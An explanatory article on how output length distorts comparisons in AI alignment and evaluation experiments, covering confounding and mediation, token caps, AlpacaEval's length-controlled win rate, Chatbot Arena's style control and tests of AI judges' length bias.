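# Output length as a confounder in AI alignment experiments

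## How an output's length can distort a comparison

Many AI alignment experiments compare texts written by language models, for example to test whether one model answers more honestly than another or whether a new training method makes answers safer. The texts being compared usually also differ in length, and many of the measures used rise or fall with length. A difference in length can therefore explain some or all of the difference in scores.

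Statisticians call a variable that creates this sort of misleading association a "confounder." Length is sometimes a confounder, but it can also play other roles, and a correction that suits one role can be harmful in another.

### Basic terms

Output length is the number of tokens a language model generates in reply to a prompt. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also generate tokens that never appear in the visible answer, and OpenAI counts these as output. Token counts from different models are not directly comparable. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the announcement of a model from April 2026, reports that the same text takes roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens in that model as in its predecessor.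 Two models could therefore write identical words and still differ by a third in measured length.

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms of this task, including scoring an answer on a scale and choosing the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of these two-way choices in which the judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. A judge has a length bias if its verdicts change with an answer's length when the quality it is meant to assess stays the same.

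Two kinds of training come up repeatedly. In supervised finetuning, developers train a model further on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect people's preferences between answers, and train a reward model to turn those preferences into a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the language model will learn to write longer answers.

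An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, to detect a property such as deception. Every token has its own activations, so a probe needs a rule for turning an answer into one score. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tests several rules, including the average over all tokens, the maximum, and the last token alone. The choice of rule affects how the score varies with length, since a maximum over 1,000 tokens has more chances to be high than a maximum over 100. Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

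### Two models that are equal at every length

Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test. Each passes 30% of the time when it writes a short answer and 70% of the time when it writes a long one. They differ only in how often they write long answers.

| | Short answers (pass rate) | Long answers (pass rate) | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% of answers (30%) | 80% of answers (70%) | 62% |
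| Model B | 80% of answers (30%) | 20% of answers (70%) | 38% |

Model A's overall rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%, and Model B's is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. The 24-point gap comes entirely from their different mixes of output lengths.

The mix of lengths can even reverse a ranking. If B improves to 35% on short answers and 75% on long ones, it beats A at both lengths, but its overall rate is 43%, still 19 points behind A. This is Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a medical treatment that appears to help patients when all the data are pooled but harms both the younger and the older ones. The paper adds the condition that the variable dividing the groups must be a confounder. A patient's age meets this condition because it precedes the treatment, but an answer's length does not precede the model that wrote it,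 so we cannot tell from the table alone whether A is the better model.

### Four roles that length can play

Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024), in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, distinguish such variables by their causal arrows. They stress that researchers generally cannot tell one kind from another by statistical analysis and have to rely on knowledge of how the data came about. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* makes the same point about confounders and mediators. Both are associated with the supposed cause and with the outcome, and they differ only in whether they lie on the causal path.

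Length can act as a confounder in a test set for a lie detector. Suppose people wrote the honest answers in one sentence each, and a language model wrote the deceptive answers in a full paragraph. A detector could then do well by counting tokens. Strictly, the common cause is the construction of the dataset, which determines both the label and the length, and length only transmits its influence to the detector's score. Holding length fixed still removes the false association between label and score, and it removes nothing of interest, because lying did not make these answers long.

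Length is a **mediator** when the thing under study affects length, and length in turn affects the score. The thing under study may also affect the score directly. Changes of model often have this structure. In the benchmark runs behind Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by 10 to 20. The longer thinking is part of how the newer model gets better results.

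Schuler and colleagues call the part of an effect that passes through the mediator the indirect effect, and the rest the direct effect. In the comparison of models A and B, the mediator is length. The total effect of using A instead of B is 24 points, and the direct effect, the difference that would remain if both wrote at the same lengths, is zero. Someone choosing a model for a task where the test is sound needs the total effect, while someone who suspects that the test rewards padding needs the direct effect. Estimating the direct effect requires assuming that nothing left out of the analysis influences both length and score. Question difficulty could violate this assumption, since hard questions may lead to long answers and low scores.

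Researchers often write "confounder" when they mean a mediator. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) use both terms in the abstract of *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, calling a preference for longer outputs a known confounder and then length difference one of the "mediators we want to control for". Their causal diagram treats length difference as a mediator. *CoLD* (2025), which concerns reward models that grade single steps of a mathematical solution, has a similar diagram, with one arrow from a step's correctness to its score and another from its length to its score. The goal is again to estimate the effect of correctness with length held constant. Calling length a confounder does little harm when everyone wants this direct effect, but it can mislead readers into concluding that the uncorrected difference wasn't real.

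Length is sometimes legitimately related to quality, because an answer's content can affect both its length and its score. A complete explanation needs more words than a partial one, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer. In such cases, removing everything that correlates with length would also remove some real differences in quality.

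*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI judges to rate how appropriately language learners phrase requests, uses simulated data to show how length bias can be measured. Polite requests contain supporting phrases, which add words, so some correlation between length and score is legitimate. In the tutorial's data, length correlates at 0.38 with the human scores and at 0.56 with the AI scores. The tutorial estimates that the AI judges reward length beyond what the human raters do by 0.23 points on the rating scale for each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words. Because the bias was deliberately built into the data, these figures demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real judges are. The method also treats the human ratings as the standard, although Dubois and colleagues point out that length affects human judgments too.

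*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures a judge's length bias by splitting answer pairs into those where the preferred answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then subtracting the judge's accuracy on the second group from its accuracy on the first. A judge that follows only content should be about equally accurate on both groups, regardless of how often the better answer is the longer one.

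A limit on output length, or a filter applied afterwards, can create a selection effect by removing answers or cutting them off, so that length affects whether a finished answer exists. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of a standard test, changing only the maximum number of tokens per answer. The model scored 0.08% with a cap of eight tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024, while the share of answers that reached the cap fell from 100% to 0.2%.

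Such a cap distorts a comparison when the two sides need different numbers of tokens. At 256 tokens Verma measured 51.55%, but only 8.4% in a separate run with the model's thinking mode switched on, because the reasoning used up all the tokens before the model could answer. Larger limits can affect strong models' scores too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the total token budget for six leading models far above its usual level. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but hardly changed on the medical benchmark HealthBench. The gains varied widely between models, the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the models could submit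 answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether each submission was correct and 8.3 when they did not, so the extra tokens alone did not produce the full gain.

Discarding unfinished answers is often a bad fix, because whether an answer finishes depends on both the model and the difficulty of the question. A wordy model would be scored mainly on its easy questions. Schuler and colleagues call a variable with two such causes a collider, and advise against selecting or stratifying on it. Unfinished answers can also be correct. At Verma's cap of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the answers finished but 51.55% were correct, so at least a tenth of all the answers were correct despite being cut off.

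The better check is to rerun the test with a higher limit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises and then falls as outputs grow longer. The pattern persisted when the limit doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and most answers that exceeded the old limit also exceeded the new one. This rules out a slightly low limit as the explanation for the pattern, but it doesn't show how the unfinished answers would have scored.

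### How chances add up over tokens

Length also matters through plain arithmetic when the outcome is "at least one": at least one false statement, say, or at least one leak of something that the model should not reveal. Let *h* be the chance that the event occurs at any given token. The chance that it does not occur there is 1 − *h*. Over *L* tokens the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *L* times, and so

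P(at least one event in *L* tokens) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*L*.

With *h* = 0.001, this comes to 9.5% for an output of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 1,000. Two models with the same tendency per token can therefore look very different if one writes ten times as much. Putting the average length into the formula can also give the wrong rate. If half of the outputs have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, the true rate is 36%, but the formula gives 42% for the average length of 550.

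The derivation assumes that the chance *h* is the same at every token and that what happens at one token does not change the chance at another. Neither assumption holds well where researchers have checked. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three models on mechanical tasks such as arithmetic and reversing lists. They report that the corresponding formula for an error-free output, (1 − *r*)^*L*, does not fit their data well, and their analysis suggests that errors at different tokens are correlated. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, and fits an error rate that grows with the length of the sequence. Risk can also grow more slowly than the derivation implies. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), only about 9% of tokens are "key" tokens,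 which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world. If a text stops adding key tokens as it gets longer, its risk of error largely stops growing.

These works deal with mistakes, and leaks may follow a different pattern. For example, a model might reveal a secret in its first sentence on 30% of prompts and never otherwise. Its leakage rate, the share of outputs that contain the secret, would be 30% whether it wrote 100 tokens or 1,000. Solving the formula for *h* would give a risk per token ten times lower for the longer outputs, which might make the wordier setting look safer even though the model leaked just as often. The formula is a useful baseline for the difference that length alone could produce, but determining whether length did produce it requires data on where in the outputs the events occur.

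### Ways of holding length fixed

Four corrections recur in the literature.

- *Matching* compares only outputs of equal or similar length.
- *Stratifying* sorts outputs into length bands, compares within each band, and averages the bands with the same weights for both sides.
- *Regression adjustment* fits an equation that predicts the score from length and from the thing under study, then computes the difference with length set equal, as the length-controlled win rate does.
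- *Residualizing* subtracts from each score the part that length predicts and compares the remainders.

Stratifying the answers of models A and B by length, with equal weight on short and long answers, gives each model 50%. This works because both models write some answers of each kind, a condition statisticians call overlap. If A wrote only long answers and B only short ones, neither matching nor stratification could compare them at similar lengths. A regression might still return a figure, but it would depend on the assumed shape of the equation rather than on comparable answers.

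## AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well language models follow instructions. In 2024, after it had become a public leaderboard, its developers changed how it computes win rates so that answers would not score higher just for being longer. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, introduced a similar correction a few months later. Researchers still report AlpacaEval's corrected score, although the models ranked at the time are now obsolete.

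### How a prompt could move the score

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each write an answer to every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers in random order and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

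The random order guards against a preference for whichever answer comes first. The developers did not correct for length at first, because the human raters in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. That was reasonable for a tool meant to help develop one model, but on a public leaderboard, model builders could exploit the judge's preference for length much further than a person's.

Dubois and colleagues ran each of six models with three prompts: the normal one, one asking for an answer as concise as possible that still gave all the necessary information, and one asking for as much detail as possible.

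| Model | Raw win rate: normal | concise | detailed | Length-controlled: normal | concise | detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 50.0% | 22.9% | 64.3% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3% | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.7% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 9.4% | 23.2% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 9.2% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
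| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 19.3% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3% when one added sentence in the prompt asked for detail instead of brevity. Claude 2.1, which normally scores far lower than GPT-4 Turbo, scored 24.4% when asked for detail, higher than GPT-4 Turbo when asked to be brief.

People read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, which is hard to justify when the ranking depends this much on a verbosity instruction. These swings don't prove that the judge was wrong, since a detailed answer can be more useful than a brief one.

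### The correction, step by step

The length-controlled win rate estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues first fit an equation that predicts the judge's verdicts, then apply it with the length difference set to zero. The equation is a logistic regression. It adds up three terms and turns the sum *z* into a probability with the function logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)):

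P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term).

The model term is one number per model, which describes how it compares with the baseline in general. The instruction term allows for the baseline being stronger on some instructions than on others, for example on coding. It multiplies a difficulty value for the instruction by a coefficient for how strongly the model's chances depend on difficulty. The length term is

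*φ* × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the length difference),

where the length difference is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's. Dividing by the standard deviation expresses this difference in units of its typical size. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1, so extra length matters less and less as the gap grows. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly the verdicts on this particular model vary with length.

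The fitting has two stages. First, a joint regression over all models estimates the difficulty of each instruction. Then, with those difficulties fixed, a separate regression for each model estimates that model's three coefficients from its 805 comparisons. Because the second stage fits each model separately, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

Suppose a model has a model term of 0.2 and a *φ* of 0.63, and the instruction term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.63 × tanh(1), or about 0.48. The terms add up to 0.68, which gives a 66% chance of winning. The correction removes the length term, which leaves 0.2 and a 55% chance. At three standard deviations, the uncorrected chance would be only 70%, because tanh has almost levelled off, and the corrected chance would still be 55%. The published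 score is the average of the corrected chances over all 805 instructions.

The length term is zero when the two answers are equally long, and it changes sign when the model and the baseline are swapped. The baseline therefore still scores 50% against itself, and the win rates of two models against each other still add up to 100%. Dividing a win rate by length would generally break both properties.

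### What changed on the leaderboard

With the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Over the six models, the normalized standard deviation of the win rate across prompts fell from 25% to 10%.

The improvement was uneven, however. Mixtral's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2 and Alpaca 7B's grew from 0.9 to 2.3. The correction had roughly doubled the win rates of the latter two models, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's range still fell in proportion to its win rate, though Alpaca 7B's did not.

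GPT-4 Turbo still loses eight points when asked to be concise. This may reflect a real drop in quality because the shorter answers left out something useful, or the regression may have removed only part of the length bias. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the prompt changed both length and content.

Proprietary models with short answers gained the most in the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 56% of the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4% and climbed five. Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most. One version of Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0% and fell eight places. Near the bottom, where scores were close together, Guanaco 13B fell 12 places when its score changed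 by half a percentage point.

Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with open-model developers exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias. We would also expect it if the developers had never looked at AlpacaEval but had trained their models using reward models with the same bias.

The main evidence that the corrected score is better, and not just less sensitive to length, is that it agrees more closely with Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation across the 38 models on both leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Two simpler corrections that the developers tried reached 0.95 and 0.96. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave a *p*-value of 0.07 for the improvement from 0.94 to 0.98, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

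### What the correction assumes

The correction treats length as an unwanted mediator, so it excludes anything a model gains through length, even when the extra length carries useful information. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models as if they wrote at equal length is a simplifying assumption.

Fitting *φ* separately for each model makes this problem harder to see. A model might write long answers mainly on instructions where it has a lot to contribute. Its *φ* would be high, partly because of the content, and the correction would remove much of its advantage. A second model with equally long answers and the same raw win rate, but whose length was unrelated to its wins, would have a *φ* near zero and keep its score. In the worked example above, the first model would drop from 66% to 55% and the second would stay at 66%. The instruction term only partly protects against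 this, since it captures how hard an instruction is for the baseline and not how much there is to say about it.

The regression may also have to estimate results at lengths that a model seldom writes, a problem called poor overlap. The June 2023 GPT-4 would have needed to write answers almost twice as long, on average, to match the baseline's length. Its estimated win rate at that length is 30.2%. When the developers asked it for as much detail as possible, its raw win rate rose only to 23.2%. The detailed answers may still have been shorter than the baseline's, or the correction may have overestimated its win rate.

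A developer could also try to game the corrected score by shortening most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The shortened answers lose and the intact ones win, so a plain regression attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Their remedy is regularization, a penalty on large values of *φ*, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. With this penalty, the manipulated model scored 12.2%, still more than three times its raw win rate. They found that the penalty had no noticeable effect on unmanipulated models.

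### Chatbot Arena and its style control

Agreement with Chatbot Arena is good evidence only if the Arena's voters judge answers well. They type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Dubois and colleagues called the result a "silver standard", because voters may also respond to surface features.

The Arena's operators soon confirmed that length was one of these. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced "style control" for the Arena's rankings. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model has a strength and the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference between their strengths. Style control adds terms for differences between the two responses in length and in their use of headers, bold text and lists. It then ranks the models by strength alone.

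Although this resembles AlpacaEval's regression, length enters in proportion to the size of the answers, as

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then normalizes. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33 before normalization, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps of 20 tokens alike. The Arena's length coefficient is also the same for all models. One developer's truncated answers would barely move it, but it can't capture a difference between models whose extra length is useful and models whose extra length is padding.

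The length coefficient was 0.249, and the largest of the three formatting coefficients, for lists, was 0.031. If one unit of the normalized length measure is one standard deviation, the length coefficient would give the longer answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the list coefficient rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

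| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Small, verbose models fell in rank, as they had on AlpacaEval. But length was not always the main reason for a change in rank. Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus two places, while controlling for formatting raised it eight, even though the formatting coefficients were small. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational, noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomized trials.

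These results complicate the earlier validation, because AlpacaEval's developers compared their corrected score with an Arena ranking that still included voters' own preference for length. The correction moved the two rankings closer together. If voters had preferred length as much as the AI judge did, it should have moved them apart. This suggests that the judge's preference for length was stronger than the voters', at least for those 38 models. Length may still deserve some credit. A judge can also agree with voters and still miss what alignment researchers care about. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between AI judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

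Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also found that human voters tended to prefer longer answers. Users of a chat application compared an answer from the model they were talking to with one from another model chosen at random. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These are raw win rates, so longer answers may have won partly because their content was better. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

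Scale AI also controls for loading time, because users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. That control alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If extra thinking makes answers both slower and better, controlling for loading time will remove some of the credit for the improvement, much as controlling for length can remove credit for useful content.

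### How people use the corrections in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot Arena grew out of LMSYS into a company, first called LMArena and now Arena, and kept style control. In April 2025 it extended the method to control for emoji and the emotional tone of answers. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the resulting ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reports that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable. LMArena's published leaderboard code includes style control, so outsiders can rerun the rankings with other features.

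Arena doesn't apply style control everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models with web search went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking by default, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added two terms to the same kind of regression for votes collected during ordinary conversations. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the preceding turns. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the rankings, lists style control as the default view for the main text leaderboard as of late October 2026.

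Models still differ widely in how much they write. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tested 76 models on 304 prompts that needed only a very short answer, such as a request for the capital of a country. It measured how many characters each model wrote beyond a minimal sufficient answer, and the models' medians differed by a factor of about ten.

AlpacaEval is now used mainly to compare training methods on small open models. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reuses AlpacaEval's 805 instructions to test how well AI judges pick the best of several answers, and scores the chosen answers by their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

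More typically, *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both win rates and treats the length-controlled one as primary. The paper modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Before this training, Gemma-3-4B had a raw win rate of 55.0% against GPT-4 Turbo and a length-controlled win rate of 39.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 16.7% and 4.8%.

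The choice of score also affects which training method looks better. The table compares ordinary DPO with the best version of the new method, each with settings chosen by length-controlled win rate.

| Model trained | Raw: DPO | Raw: new method | Length-controlled: DPO | Length-controlled: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 18.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.2% | 55.6% | 41.1% | 42.2% |
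| Mistral-7B | 26.8% | 27.8% | 32.6% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

The new method wins on both scores only for Gemma. For Qwen it loses on the raw win rate but wins on the length-controlled one, and for Mistral the reverse is true. For Llama it ties on the raw win rate and is slightly behind on the length-controlled one. All the gaps are under 1.5 points, and He and colleagues tried at least nine settings for the new method but only three for ordinary DPO, which gave the new method more chances to score high by luck. When differences are this small, the length correction can change which method a paper reports as the winner.

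## Whether AI judges reward length or the content it carries

An AI judge that prefers longer answers may be rewarding length itself or the useful content in the extra words. AlpacaEval's regression can't separate these explanations because length and content vary together in the answers it analyses. To separate them, researchers have to change one while holding the other fixed.

### Desirability and information mass

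Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It reflects properties such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the instruction, which the paper measures by conditional entropy. Entropy measures unpredictability, so new material adds to it and repetition adds almost nothing. Longer answers usually, but not always, have more information mass.

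The judge in these experiments was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, which also wrote the baseline answers. Hu and colleagues varied desirability by prompting GPT-4 for biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic answers, while keeping their average entropy close to that of its normal answers. These answers won far less than half of their comparisons with the normal ones, while answers prompted to be relevant or logical won more than half.

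Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without changing its entropy, and its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. This judge therefore did not reward every kind of extra text, although a verbatim copy is much easier to spot than ordinary padding.

To vary information mass, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 16.0% and the detailed ones 65.8%, and the detailed answers also had higher entropy. This half of the experiment is weaker because a detailed answer may also be more accurate or relevant than a concise one, even though the prompts did not ask for any change in desirability. The experiments also don't test whether the two parts are additive, as the formula assumes.

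A further test asked GPT-4 to keep its answers within set word ranges, and compared them with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Average entropy | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Each step adds roughly 200 words, but the gains in entropy and win rate shrink, and the last step lowers the win rate. A judge that gave a fixed reward per word would not produce this pattern. Most of it might come from a judge whose preference for length levels off, but that would not explain the final drop, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a loss of desirability in overlong answers.

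### AdapAlpaca

The answers in these five ranges became the references for AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares answers of similar length. If a model's answer has 500 words, the judge compares it with the reference from the 400-to-600-word range. Hu and colleagues also asked 25 people who work with language models to judge the same comparisons. The "enhanced" prompt in the table was a request for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

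| GPT-4's prompt | AlpacaEval: people | AlpacaEval: judge | AdapAlpaca: people | AdapAlpaca: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Matching answers by length cut the judge's gap between concise and detailed answers from 50 points to 27. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, because a 50-word answer and a 190-word answer fall into the same range. On these answers, people favored detail about as much as the judge did, with gaps of 51 points before matching and 26 after.

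Hu and colleagues consider AdapAlpaca more reliable than the length-controlled win rate, which was 35.2% for the concise answers, compared with 10.8% when people judged them. That comparison is unfair because people's votes partly reward length, an effect the length-controlled win rate is designed to exclude.

AdapAlpaca also reports how DPO training changed models' win rates. DPO lengthened the average answer of Tülu 2 70B, an open model, from 184 to 267 words and raised its win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. The gains were 6.5 and 5.1 points for the 13B model, and 4.7 and 3.2 for the 7B model. Most of the improvement therefore remained when the reference answers were matched for length. The gains on the two benchmarks are not strictly comparable, however, because the shorter references also made the test easier for all three models.

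Hu and colleagues published the final version of the paper in November 2025, but its main results are for a judge that was two years old by then.

### Padding and truncating answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five somewhat newer judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 (14 May 2025 version), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiments ran from April to June 2025. The Gemini and GPT-4o names were aliases, which can point to different versions over time.

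For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. It then elaborated on each answer without adding new facts. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. Each judge could choose either version or call a tie, and a tie was the expected verdict. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no preference.

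For the truncation test, Soumik took 25 complete answers averaging 485 words and cut them at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length. Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the complete answer.

| Judge | Padding score | Padding score, reasoning prompt | Padding score, combined prompt | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
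| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The first padding column and the truncation column come from a minimal prompt. The reasoning prompt asks for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The combined prompt adds a scoring rubric and runs each comparison in both orders.

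A score of +0.40 over 50 pairs means that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in 20 more pairs than it chose the shorter one. The split could be 35 to 15 with no ties, or 20 to 0 with 30 ties. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these scores. If there were no ties, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about ±0.25 for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which exclude zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash's interval would run from −0.03 to +0.51 and Claude's from −0.40 to +0.16. Ties would narrow these intervals. Claude's slight preference for unpadded answers amounts to a difference of six pairs and could well be chance. The truncation results are also imprecise. A score of 25 correct out of 25 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 86%, and Llama's 22 out of 25 is compatible with anything from 69% to 97%.

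In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length. In these pairs, about a third of the test, choosing the longer answer meant choosing the original, so the score measures a preference for length more than for filler. One passage in the paper says that all five judges penalized the longer answers. This claim contradicts the paper's own table and appears to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused an answer's position with its length.

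The truncation test can't separate the two explanations by itself, because a judge that only counted words would also pick the complete answer. It is most informative for Claude and GPT-4o, which showed no clear preference for length under the minimal prompt, so their high accuracy suggests that they responded to the missing content. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have responded to both length and content. It chose the longer answer in at most 70% of the padding pairs but in all of the truncation pairs, although the longer answer was a little under three times as long in both tests. However, the absolute gap was larger in the truncation pairs, at about 300 words compared with 114.

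### Whether padding changes only length

A preference for padded answers shows a preference for length only if nothing else about the answers changed. Soumik acknowledges that filler written by Gemini 2.5 Flash may not resemble the padding that people write. A model that expands a 64-word answer may also smooth its transitions, explain a step or add a list. Some readers would find that version better even though it contains no new facts. Formatting alone could matter a good deal. In a separate test of the same content with and without Markdown, four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. Soumik checked the Markdown preference against two human annotators but did not do this for the padded answers. Having a model rewrite both the short and long versions would remove some of these differences.

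*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of light padding. A model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to each answer, and judges scored single answers from 1 to 10. A human check found that the padded answers kept the rated quality of the originals. Llama 3.1 8B scored the padded answers 0.04 to 0.32 points higher across nine benchmarks, or 0.16 on average, when scores typically varied by about 1.5 points. This effect is small, but the preference could still be much stronger in pairwise tests, where a slight advantage can decide between two otherwise equal answers.

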